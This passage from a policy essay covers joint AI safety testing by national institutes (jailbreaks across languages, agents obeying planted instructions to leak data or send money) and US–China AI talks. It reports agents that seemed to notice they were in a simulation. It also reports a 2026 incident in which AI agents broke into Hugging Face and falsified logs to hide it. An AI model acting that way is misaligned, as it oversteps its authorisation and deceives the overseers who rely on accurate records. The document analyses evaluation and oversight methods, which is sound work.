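| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The British and American institutes reported margins of error of about half a point, which account only for random variation. The differences between the institutes' scores were many times larger.

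In mathematics, the cause was technical. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they shared their code and the model's answers, they found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and how much it allowed the model to write. In Singapore's initial results, the model appeared to get one problem in ten wrong. After the correction, it was about one in 26.

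In the reading test, the American staff asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Neither approach was a mistake. The American results were closer to the best the model could do, and the others were closer to what an ordinary user would get. Someone who worries about a model has good reason to prefer the first measure, while a sceptic may well prefer the second. If they don't agree beforehand on which to use, they can end up arguing about the instructions instead of the model.

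Soviet and American seismologists had a similar dispute in 1959 over which instruments and readings to trust and never resolved it, whereas the AI institutes explained their differences within weeks. It must have helped that the institutes were willing to share everything and that Llama's performance on school mathematics did not matter to any government.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether a model's safeguards hold when people write to it in different languages. Singapore and Japan led the work. The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both open-weight models. They put together about 700 prompts in English and translated most of them into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts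 to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and staff who knew each language judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that these staff found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. It names the two models but does not say which got which score, so readers cannot use the figures to rank them.

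Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The difference was largest for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

Another AI model also graded every answer, a method called LLM-as-a-judge because the grader is a large language model. This is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of answers in ten languages. But the judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

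The judge most often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this answer, but the human annotator rejected it.

Human verdicts can depend on where the annotator lives. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The request was therefore harmless there, and an annotator in another country might correctly have reached the opposite verdict.

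Britain led a second part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. Its institute tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, including some that Japan and South Korea had translated. This time the members agreed on their instructions to the model before they started, so they didn't have to reconcile their results later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating any of the results as a sign that a model is safe or ready for release.

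### Agents that leak data and commit fraud

The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over several steps. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the others used test software that its institute had written. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. They explain that the members cared more about problems of method than about the scores because agent testing is so new.

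Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested a large closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights private, and a smaller open-weight one. Seah and colleagues call them Model A and Model B. Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent agreed to send someone's money to a stranger.

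There were three kinds of task:

- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send private data or money to someone else. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
- A user asks for something harmless that could go wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask what to do.

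On average, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B passed 23%. Their best results in any language were about 57% and 35%. Both were below the average for jailbreaks, the weakest category in the second exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and topics had changed, but it suggests that safeguards work less well when a model acts than when it only answers questions.

An agent could fail without doing anything dangerous. Failures included harmless tasks that it could not complete because it used a tool wrongly or the tool broke, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The French team concluded that a single pass rate covering all three kinds of task is extremely hard to interpret.

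A pass could be just as misleading to a government that relied on the score alone. In the tasks on leaks, Model B did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read through the records and concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi and at operating the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

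Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation, at least twice with Model A in English and five times with Model B. In one case, an agent applied for an American Social Security number under an invented identity, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know what an agent like this would do if it thought the task was real.

### How often the AI judges agreed with people

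Two more models, C and D, also judged the agents' behaviour. Their verdicts were kept out of the human annotators' main worksheet to avoid influencing the annotators. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that Model C disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time on average, and Model D about 28%. The rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

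Agreement on 77% of cases is a modest result, because the human annotators passed only about 35% of the agents' responses. A judge that failed every response without reading it would have agreed with the annotators about 65% of the time. Models C and D did only somewhat better than that.

The errors are also large compared with the differences that testers want to measure. In a set of 156 tasks, a disagreement rate of 23% means about 36 disputed verdicts, whereas a difference of two percentage points in the pass rate is about three tasks. Testers who relied on the judges alone could easily miss a real difference between two languages or report one that does not exist.

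The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some also passed agents that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance. Testers could not apply the same correction to every language, because in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the annotators. They would need to check the judges against people in each language.

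The human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some preferred to mark unclear cases as impossible to assess, while others chose pass or fail. Two people might therefore also have disagreed on some of the cases where the judges and the annotators did.

### How test settings changed the results

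Britain led the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, and Australia and the European Union's AI Office also ran tests. The testers used two open-weight models, E and F, and two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. In each task, the agent must break through some protection to find a hidden piece of text. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every task, then repeated the tests, changing one setting at a time.

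The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. The token limit caps the amount of text, counted in words and parts of words, that an agent can use on one attempt.

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harder benchmark (Cybench instead of Intercode) | Success fell from about 68% to 11% for Model E, and from 57% to 8% for Model F |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, and Model F was much less sensitive |
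| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | Slightly lower success, and much more text used |

The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. Model E would look capable of hacking on one public benchmark and almost incapable on the other, so one benchmark is not enough to judge whether a model can hack.

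The effect of temperature depended on the model. South Korea's institute varied it in the tests on fraud and leaks and found no significant difference for Model A. In the cybersecurity tests, it clearly harmed Model E's performance. But according to the best-practice advice at the end of the report, which UK AISI repeats in its summary, Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected. Someone seems to have swapped the labels. The mistake did no harm here because no decision depended on it, but it could have been serious in a report used to decide whether a company could release a model.

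The tests themselves had faults. One task told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, failed connections and similar problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have worked around these problems. Such faults are serious in tests for dangerous abilities, because a broken test makes a model look safer than it is.

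### Which members ran the models

A joint investigation should leave each party able to check the result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues used the published records to find out what each member had done. They counted 29 roles, with ten in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States missed. They had found no later exercise as of October 2026.

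In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom did both every time. Australia ran some tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the European Union did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ever ran a model.

For the third exercise, Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the material into Kiswahili and annotated the results. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method, which was least reliable in Kiswahili and two other languages. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test does not give an institute the power to run one on its own terms. They recommend that every member get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

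The records can't support a much stronger conclusion. As Adan and colleagues point out, a report may omit some of what a member did, and Canada may have preferred to concentrate on languages. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 roles are blank. Official accounts also sometimes differ. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader of the July exercise, while the exercise's report credits only Singapore and Britain.

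This division of labour is less worrying than China's control of the evidence in the WHO study. Anyone can download the models from the first two exercises, and Singapore has published the multilingual test questions. Kenya or a sceptical outsider could therefore repeat much of that work, given enough computing power. The third exercise is harder to check because its report does not name the models, and two of the four in the part on fraud and leaks were closed.

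### What the best-practice document leaves out

The members agreed on eight principles at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. For example, testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should also report how uncertain their results are and consider different languages and cultures.

The members and the companies they consulted did not settle whether every test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what testers with limited money should do first, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

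Britain, which coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2026, promised more detailed guidance. The network then published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for testers who are independent of the developer. The guide explains how to choose a benchmark, check that it measures the right thing, run it and look for faults.

Some of the advice deals with problems the members had faced themselves. Testers should score every model the same way, but they may tailor their instructions to each model if they want to know the best it can do. This would have explained the three reading scores in the pilot. Testers who use an AI judge should compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

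The document covers only tests that a computer can grade, most of them tests of ability. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out studies of whether AI gives people more help than an internet search would in doing something dangerous. Those are closer to what sceptics and worried experts argue about, as the METR question showed.

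It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not help with writing a decision rule, which may be the most important gap.

### Tests before release and tests by a rival

The American and British institutes have also tested models together before their public release. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December.

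The institutes had better access than the network had in its exercises, and they used it to look at more worrying abilities, including biology and hacking. They still depended on the companies for the models, had limited time, and had no power to stop a release. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published this finding about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

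Tests of this kind can still lead to changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. The company said it fixed them within one business day. It had an obvious interest in fixing them and gave up little by doing so. A finding that called for a delay of several months would be a harder test of whether companies act on what the institutes find.

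In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published their findings that August. Each company gave the other access through its commercial API, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of whether models make up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall.

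These findings are more believable than a company's report on its own model, because both companies published unflattering results about themselves and a rival has good reason to look hard for faults. But no release depended on the findings, since all the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the results came out. The companies also compete for customers more than they disagree about whether advanced AI could be dangerous, so the exercise did not bring together the two sides of the main argument.

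### Does method have to come first?

An obvious criticism of the network is that its joint investigations have not addressed the dispute over AI risk. Its members already agree that governments should test AI models. Most people who think such testing is a waste of time are outside the network, as is China. The United States, which voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, took part in only two of the three exercises. No member promised to act if a model scored badly, and it is unclear what a government should have done after learning that an unnamed agent had passed 46% of its tasks.

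The best reply is that the institutes had to learn to run the tests reliably before anyone could use the results. Two governments can't settle an argument with a test if one gets 90%, the other gets 96%, and neither knows why. If the three institutes had started with a model that one of them wanted to ban, each would have had a strong incentive to defend its own numbers instead of looking for the error.

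The Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear tests is a good precedent. It worked only on methods for two decades, and governments used the results when they wanted a test ban.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the report on the network's second exercise. Although it is only a citation, it is an early sign that others are using the network's work, and a shared method might begin to spread this way.

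However, the precedent is weaker for AI because what is being measured changes quickly. An underground explosion shook the ground in the same way in 1996 as in 1976, but the institutes began by testing a model that answered questions and within a year needed to test agents. Their 2026 guidance still does not cover agents, although the third exercise had shown that the methods needed the most work there.

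I think the reply was convincing in 2024 and is becoming less so. The institutes now know enough to try a small test whose result matters to somebody. Two governments that disagree about AI agents could choose a set of harmful tasks, agree on the instructions and scoring in advance, and first run the test on an agent that both consider harmless. They could also write down what pass rate would lead them to ask a developer for stronger safeguards. The pilot report suggests that institutes register their plans before a test. Those plans could include this decision rule, though it would be by far the hardest part to agree on.

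### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** They disputed very little. They wanted to know how to test AI models reliably, and they left aside how dangerous the models are.
2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** The leading institutes ran most of the tests, and staff from other members translated prompts and judged answers in their own languages. Most of the models were open to anyone, but the third exercise also used closed ones and kept all its models anonymous.
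3. **What did they find?** Small differences in method can change a score by several points, AI judges often disagree with people, and agents passed fewer safety tests than models that only answered questions.
4. **Did any party change its position?** The institutes corrected their scores and improved their methods. No member is known to have changed its view of AI risk because of the exercises.
5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** There has been no binding decision and the members did not plan one. Two years after the pilot, they had produced guidance that testers are free to ignore.

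## United States–China talks on AI testing and proposed research facilities

China is outside the International Network, so American and Chinese testers will examine an AI model together only if their governments arrange it. The governments opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. By early December they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents, and American officials expected the two sides to compare how they test models. Neither had announced a joint test. Researchers have also proposed shared laboratories modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, but these would take much longer to set up.

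### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan for trade negotiations and proposed that the two countries set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet answered. According to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

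Presidents Trump and Xi took up the idea later that week at a summit in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House described the outcome in similar terms, but called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. It said the two leaders had agreed to use that name, although the Chinese statement still called the technology AI.

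An exchange of views does not require either side to measure anything. Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (reported in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The fullest description of China's aims comes from *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. After speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators, it named three subjects for the November talks: agreeing on how to grade risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control; settling which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report; and giving China and other countries a fuller part in discussions of AI.

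Testing is not on that list, but the two agendas are related. Testers can't look for a severe loss of control until someone has defined it, and two governments that agreed on a definition would already have part of a decision rule.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement Bessent described.

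Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises a question that even Bessent's version leaves open, among others, which is whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The report also notes that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on a narrower rule, that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen he had spoken against "any form of globalist regulation". He may see a two-country arrangement as different, but he has not explained how.

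Little of this seems to have started. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the incident channel was not yet working and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to people who spoke to Reuters, cited in VOA (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on the 27th. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of that round's results.

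Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Because the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, a breakdown in those talks over tariffs or rare earths could easily interrupt it.

### Exchanging methods and testing together

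Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, which requires much less than joint testing. In an exchange, each government explains which tasks it sets a model, how it words the instructions, who grades the answers and what score would worry it. Neither has to show the other a model or a result. This would still be useful, since the American, British and Singaporean institutes could not get matching scores on school mathematics until they compared their software. But each government would keep testing its own country's models, and the other would have to take its word for the results.

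In a joint test, both governments run an agreed test on the same model and compare the results. It would be easiest to start with open-weight models, which companies in both countries publish. Each government could test one American and one Chinese model on its own computers, and the two could then exchange full records. Neither would have to hand over a secret model, and each could check the other's work, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear test explosions in 1988.

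This plan's weakness is that dangerous abilities will often appear first in companies' unreleased models. To test those models, one country's experts would need supervised access to the other country's most valuable software.

The governments may also have been testing for different things. China requires companies to test and register many public AI services, mainly to keep out forbidden content. The United States relies largely on voluntary promises. On 3 December the companies that had signed a White House AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An American team worried about hacking and a Chinese team worried about banned political content could exchange methods for months without learning much about each other's main concern.

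Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the governments take up the more ambitious subject of what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this would attach consequences to test results, which exchanging methods does not do. It would also be much harder to reach, particularly for a president who dislikes regulation.

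### What a joint inquiry would need

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. In late August, OpenAI and two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the intrusion.

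Suppose that similar agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead. The Chinese government would want to know whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. That question would be an unusually clear crux between the two countries, because the answer would change how China responded.

A call on the incident channel would not by itself show whether an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that it was. The American government says it was an accident, but it would probably say so either way, so the officials stay at 30%. Suppose they then receive detailed logs that fit an accident. Because such logs are hard to forge convincingly, they think they would see them 90% of the time after a real accident and 10% of the time after an attack. Their estimate falls to under 5%. The channel will therefore be much more useful if it carries evidence as well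 as assurances.

If AI agents can alter the logs of what they did, investigators need a copy that the agents could not write to, or one kept by someone else. A break-in usually leaves at least two records, because the victim's computers keep their own. An agreement could require both sides to preserve their records from the first alert onward and to compare them.

Investigators also need access to the agents' instructions, their messages to each other and the model itself. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, a finding it could hardly have made without extensive records from OpenAI. To find out whether the behaviour would recur, investigators would have to run the same model in the same setting. An American company might let American evaluators do that, but would be far more reluctant to admit a Chinese government team. The two countries could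 agree on a list of acceptable evaluators before an incident occurs, since neither will trust an evaluator the other proposes during a crisis.

The third requirement is an agreement on publication. The company will want to remove trade secrets, and both governments will want to remove anything that helps attackers. All three should decide beforehand who may cut what, when the report must appear, and whether investigators who disagree may publish their own view. Without such terms, readers may be unable to tell which conclusions came from the evidence and which from bargaining, as happened with WHO's joint report on Wuhan.

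Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could notify each other of serious AI incidents, both would need rules requiring their own large AI companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the text also has to define an incident. He asked whether the definition would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

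### Proposals for a shared laboratory

Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe. Others want one that builds advanced AI, and a few of them want it to be the only place in the world allowed to do so.

The best-known plan for a safety laboratory is the AI Safety Project, one of four possible bodies described by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them a great deal of computing power and access to companies' most advanced models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* uses CERN and ITER, an international fusion project, as examples. The AI Safety Project would only do research, and separate bodies would build scientific consensus, set standards and spread access to the technology.

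In *CERN for AI* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a European-led laboratory. The laboratory would build its own general-purpose AI models and concentrate on making them trustworthy, partly so that Europe would depend less on American and Chinese companies. The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The European Commission has since started RAISE, a much smaller pilot with about €100 million that mainly helps scientists use AI in their work.

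Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis make the most far-reaching proposal, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The paper explicitly does not consider whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

| | AI Safety Project | European CERN for AI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
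| Purpose | Research on making AI safe | Build trustworthy models in Europe | Develop all advanced AI in one secure institution |
| Members | Leading researchers, perhaps from a limited group of countries | European countries and close partners | States that accept the ban |
| Access to models | Companies would have to grant it | It would build its own | It would have the only ones |
| Funding | Presumably member states, as at CERN | Governments and private partners | Member states |
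| What follows from findings | Other bodies and governments decide | Members use the models | The consortium decides what to build |

Of these proposals, the AI Safety Project is closest to a joint investigation. A government could join it without first accepting that advanced AI is very dangerous. MAGIC would require governments to close down their own AI companies, which none would do unless it was already convinced of the danger. MAGIC might be a sensible response to a finding of serious danger, but it can't be used to reach one. The European laboratory would have to include rivals to settle anything between them, and the main reason for building it is to compete with them.

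The AI Safety Project's weak point is access to companies' newest models. Its researchers would learn most from these models, but the companies have good commercial reasons to refuse access. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how models are built and are among the people best placed to apply the project's findings.

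### Research agendas and tools to pace development

The Singapore Consensus (2025) and its 2026 successor propose shared work that doesn't require a new facility. The 2025 edition grew out of a meeting of over a hundred researchers, including some from American and Chinese institutions. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies areas of mutual interest, where competitors gain by sharing because the results wouldn't win customers for any of them. Aircraft manufacturers share safety information for the same reason. Neither edition set up a fund or gave anyone access to a model, and no government promised to act on the research.

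The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, asks for international work on tools to pace AI development. Governments would still have to negotiate who would join, who would pay and which models participants could examine. A government might be willing to slow down if others did too, but refuse because it could not tell whether they were keeping their word. The research could remove that objection by producing a reliable way to check, for example, how much computing power a data centre used to train a model.

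Better seismology weakened a similar objection to a nuclear test ban, that secret tests could go undetected, but governments that wanted to keep testing found other reasons to oppose a ban. A tool for pacing AI would therefore help most with governments that really are reluctant to agree to limits because they cannot check on others.

### The fear of leaks

The main objection to all this work is that a rival may learn something useful from it. Trump raised this objection after the September summit, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

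Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examine this objection in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They distinguish four ways joint safety research could do harm. It could advance dangerous abilities for everyone, help a rival catch up, expose secrets (such as how a company trains its models or what a government knows about weapons), or give a rival the chance to do damage directly, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

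They then compare several kinds of safety research and find two that look suitable for rivals to work on together. One is verification, or ways to check a claim about a model or a data centre without seeing everything inside it. The other is shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing or for handling incidents. Work on shared infrastructure and on evaluating dangerous abilities carries more risk. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon, for example, requires questions and answers that a government would not want to share with anyone.

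On this analysis, Bessent's exchange of practices and the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for are among the safer things to share. A joint test of an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities is among the riskiest, although worried people would learn the most from it. The study argues its case carefully but does not measure what has leaked from past projects, so a cautious official could accept its categories and still disagree about what is safe to share.

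Methods of testing a model are also hard to separate from methods of making it perform well. In the pilot by three government institutes, the American team got the best reading score after working longest on its instructions to the model. Someone who learned those instructions would learn both how to test the model and how to improve its performance. Sharing such instructions is probably a small risk for a reading test, but it could be a serious one for a hacking test.

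A leak usually gives a rival something it would have worked out later anyway, so the harm depends on how much later. If China is a year behind, a secret about last year's models is worth much less than one about next year's. Trump already makes a similar distinction for hardware. KJZZ reports that he said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". The two governments could likewise begin with older models, although these would be less informative about current risks.

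To reduce the risk further, Ho and colleagues suggest limiting who may join, dividing up information inside the laboratory and reviewing results before publication. Visitors could also bring their own test questions and watch them run on the host's computers without receiving a copy of the model. In 1988, Soviet and American teams measured each other's nuclear explosions without learning how the devices worked, even though nuclear weapons were at least as sensitive as AI models are now.

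### Beijing's position

Xi has called for cooperation on safety more readily than Trump has. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The country that is behind is naturally keener on sharing, so Xi's words do not show how much access he would give foreigners to Chinese models, and the WHO study is a reason to doubt that he would give much.

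China also objects to being left out. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, partly against theft and smuggling. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reports. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry criticised American limits on chips and on renting computing power overseas. The ministry also rejected American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, saying they had no factual basis, according to *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party.

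These quarrels make the leakage objection harder to answer. American officials believe that Chinese companies already steal their technology, so they will suspect that a joint laboratory would make theft easier. Chinese officials believe that the United States uses security as an excuse to hold their companies back, so they may see every limit on access as another such excuse. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. That confidence also gives him a reason to share very little in them.

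### CERN, ITER and the pace of AI

CERN is an encouraging precedent in some ways. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, four years after the Second World War. Eleven countries set up a provisional council in 1952, and scientists began planning machines while the governments were still negotiating. The convention came into force in September 1954 with twelve members, and the first accelerator started up in 1957. Members pay roughly according to their national income. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

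Those two rules helped the members trust each other, but an AI laboratory could hardly adopt them. Almost any advance in general-purpose AI has military uses, and some results about dangerous abilities would be unsafe to publish. The physicists also needed each other's money, because few European countries could afford a large accelerator alone. Companies already own the most powerful AI equipment, so a joint laboratory would have to ask them for access or buy its own at great expense.

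ITER is a better guide to how rivals work together. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community began designing the reactor in 1988. The United States left in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, when China also joined. The members then argued over whether to build in France or Japan. They signed the agreement in November 2006, 21 years after Gorbachev's proposal. Under the timetable presented in 2024, research at the reactor will begin in 2034.

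The project has nevertheless kept the United States, Russia and China in one organisation through years of very bad relations. Members mostly contribute parts instead of cash, so each government can spend its share at home. All members may use the resulting knowledge, and they can share it freely because fusion is not yet profitable.

AI is moving much faster than either project did. One common measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimates that one version of this measure doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The table shows how many such doublings would fit into the time three joint projects took.

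| Project | Interval | Time taken | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint nuclear test measurement | From the agreement to the first explosion, 1987–88 | 8 months | 2 |
| CERN | From the proposal to the convention's entry into force, 1949–54 | 4 years 9 months | 14 |
| ITER | From the proposal to the signed agreement, 1985–2006 | 21 years | 63 |

Two doublings turn a one-hour task into a four-hour task, and fourteen turn it into a task of more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Sixty-three doublings would give a number too large to be meaningful. Even fourteen may be too many, since progress could slow long before then. METR, whose task suite underlies much of this work, already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A longer task also doesn't necessarily mean a greater danger.

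Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to wait for a new laboratory. If the United States and China began negotiating one now and matched CERN's pace, it would open in the early 2030s to study systems that nobody can describe today. Governments might have to make decisions about several generations of AI models before its staff had published anything.

An AI laboratory wouldn't need a tunnel or a reactor, and could start with rented computers and a few dozen researchers. The American and British AI safety institutes both began in late 2023 and had tested a new model together within a year, but they belonged to close allies and worked with willing companies. Eastern and Western rivals did share a research centre, IIASA, near Vienna, but its staff worked mainly on problems such as energy and pollution, where neither side had a lead to protect.

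The nuclear measurements of 1988 are probably the best model for a first step. They answered one narrow question, needed no new organisation, and took eight months from the agreement to the first explosion. For AI, the two governments might similarly run a single test of whether agents stay within the limits their users set, using one American and one Chinese open-weight model. A laboratory could still follow later, and by then the governments would have some practice in working together.

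### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** The United States and China disagree about who should make rules for AI and about how much to share. They have not publicly named a disputed fact about AI risk that they want to investigate together.
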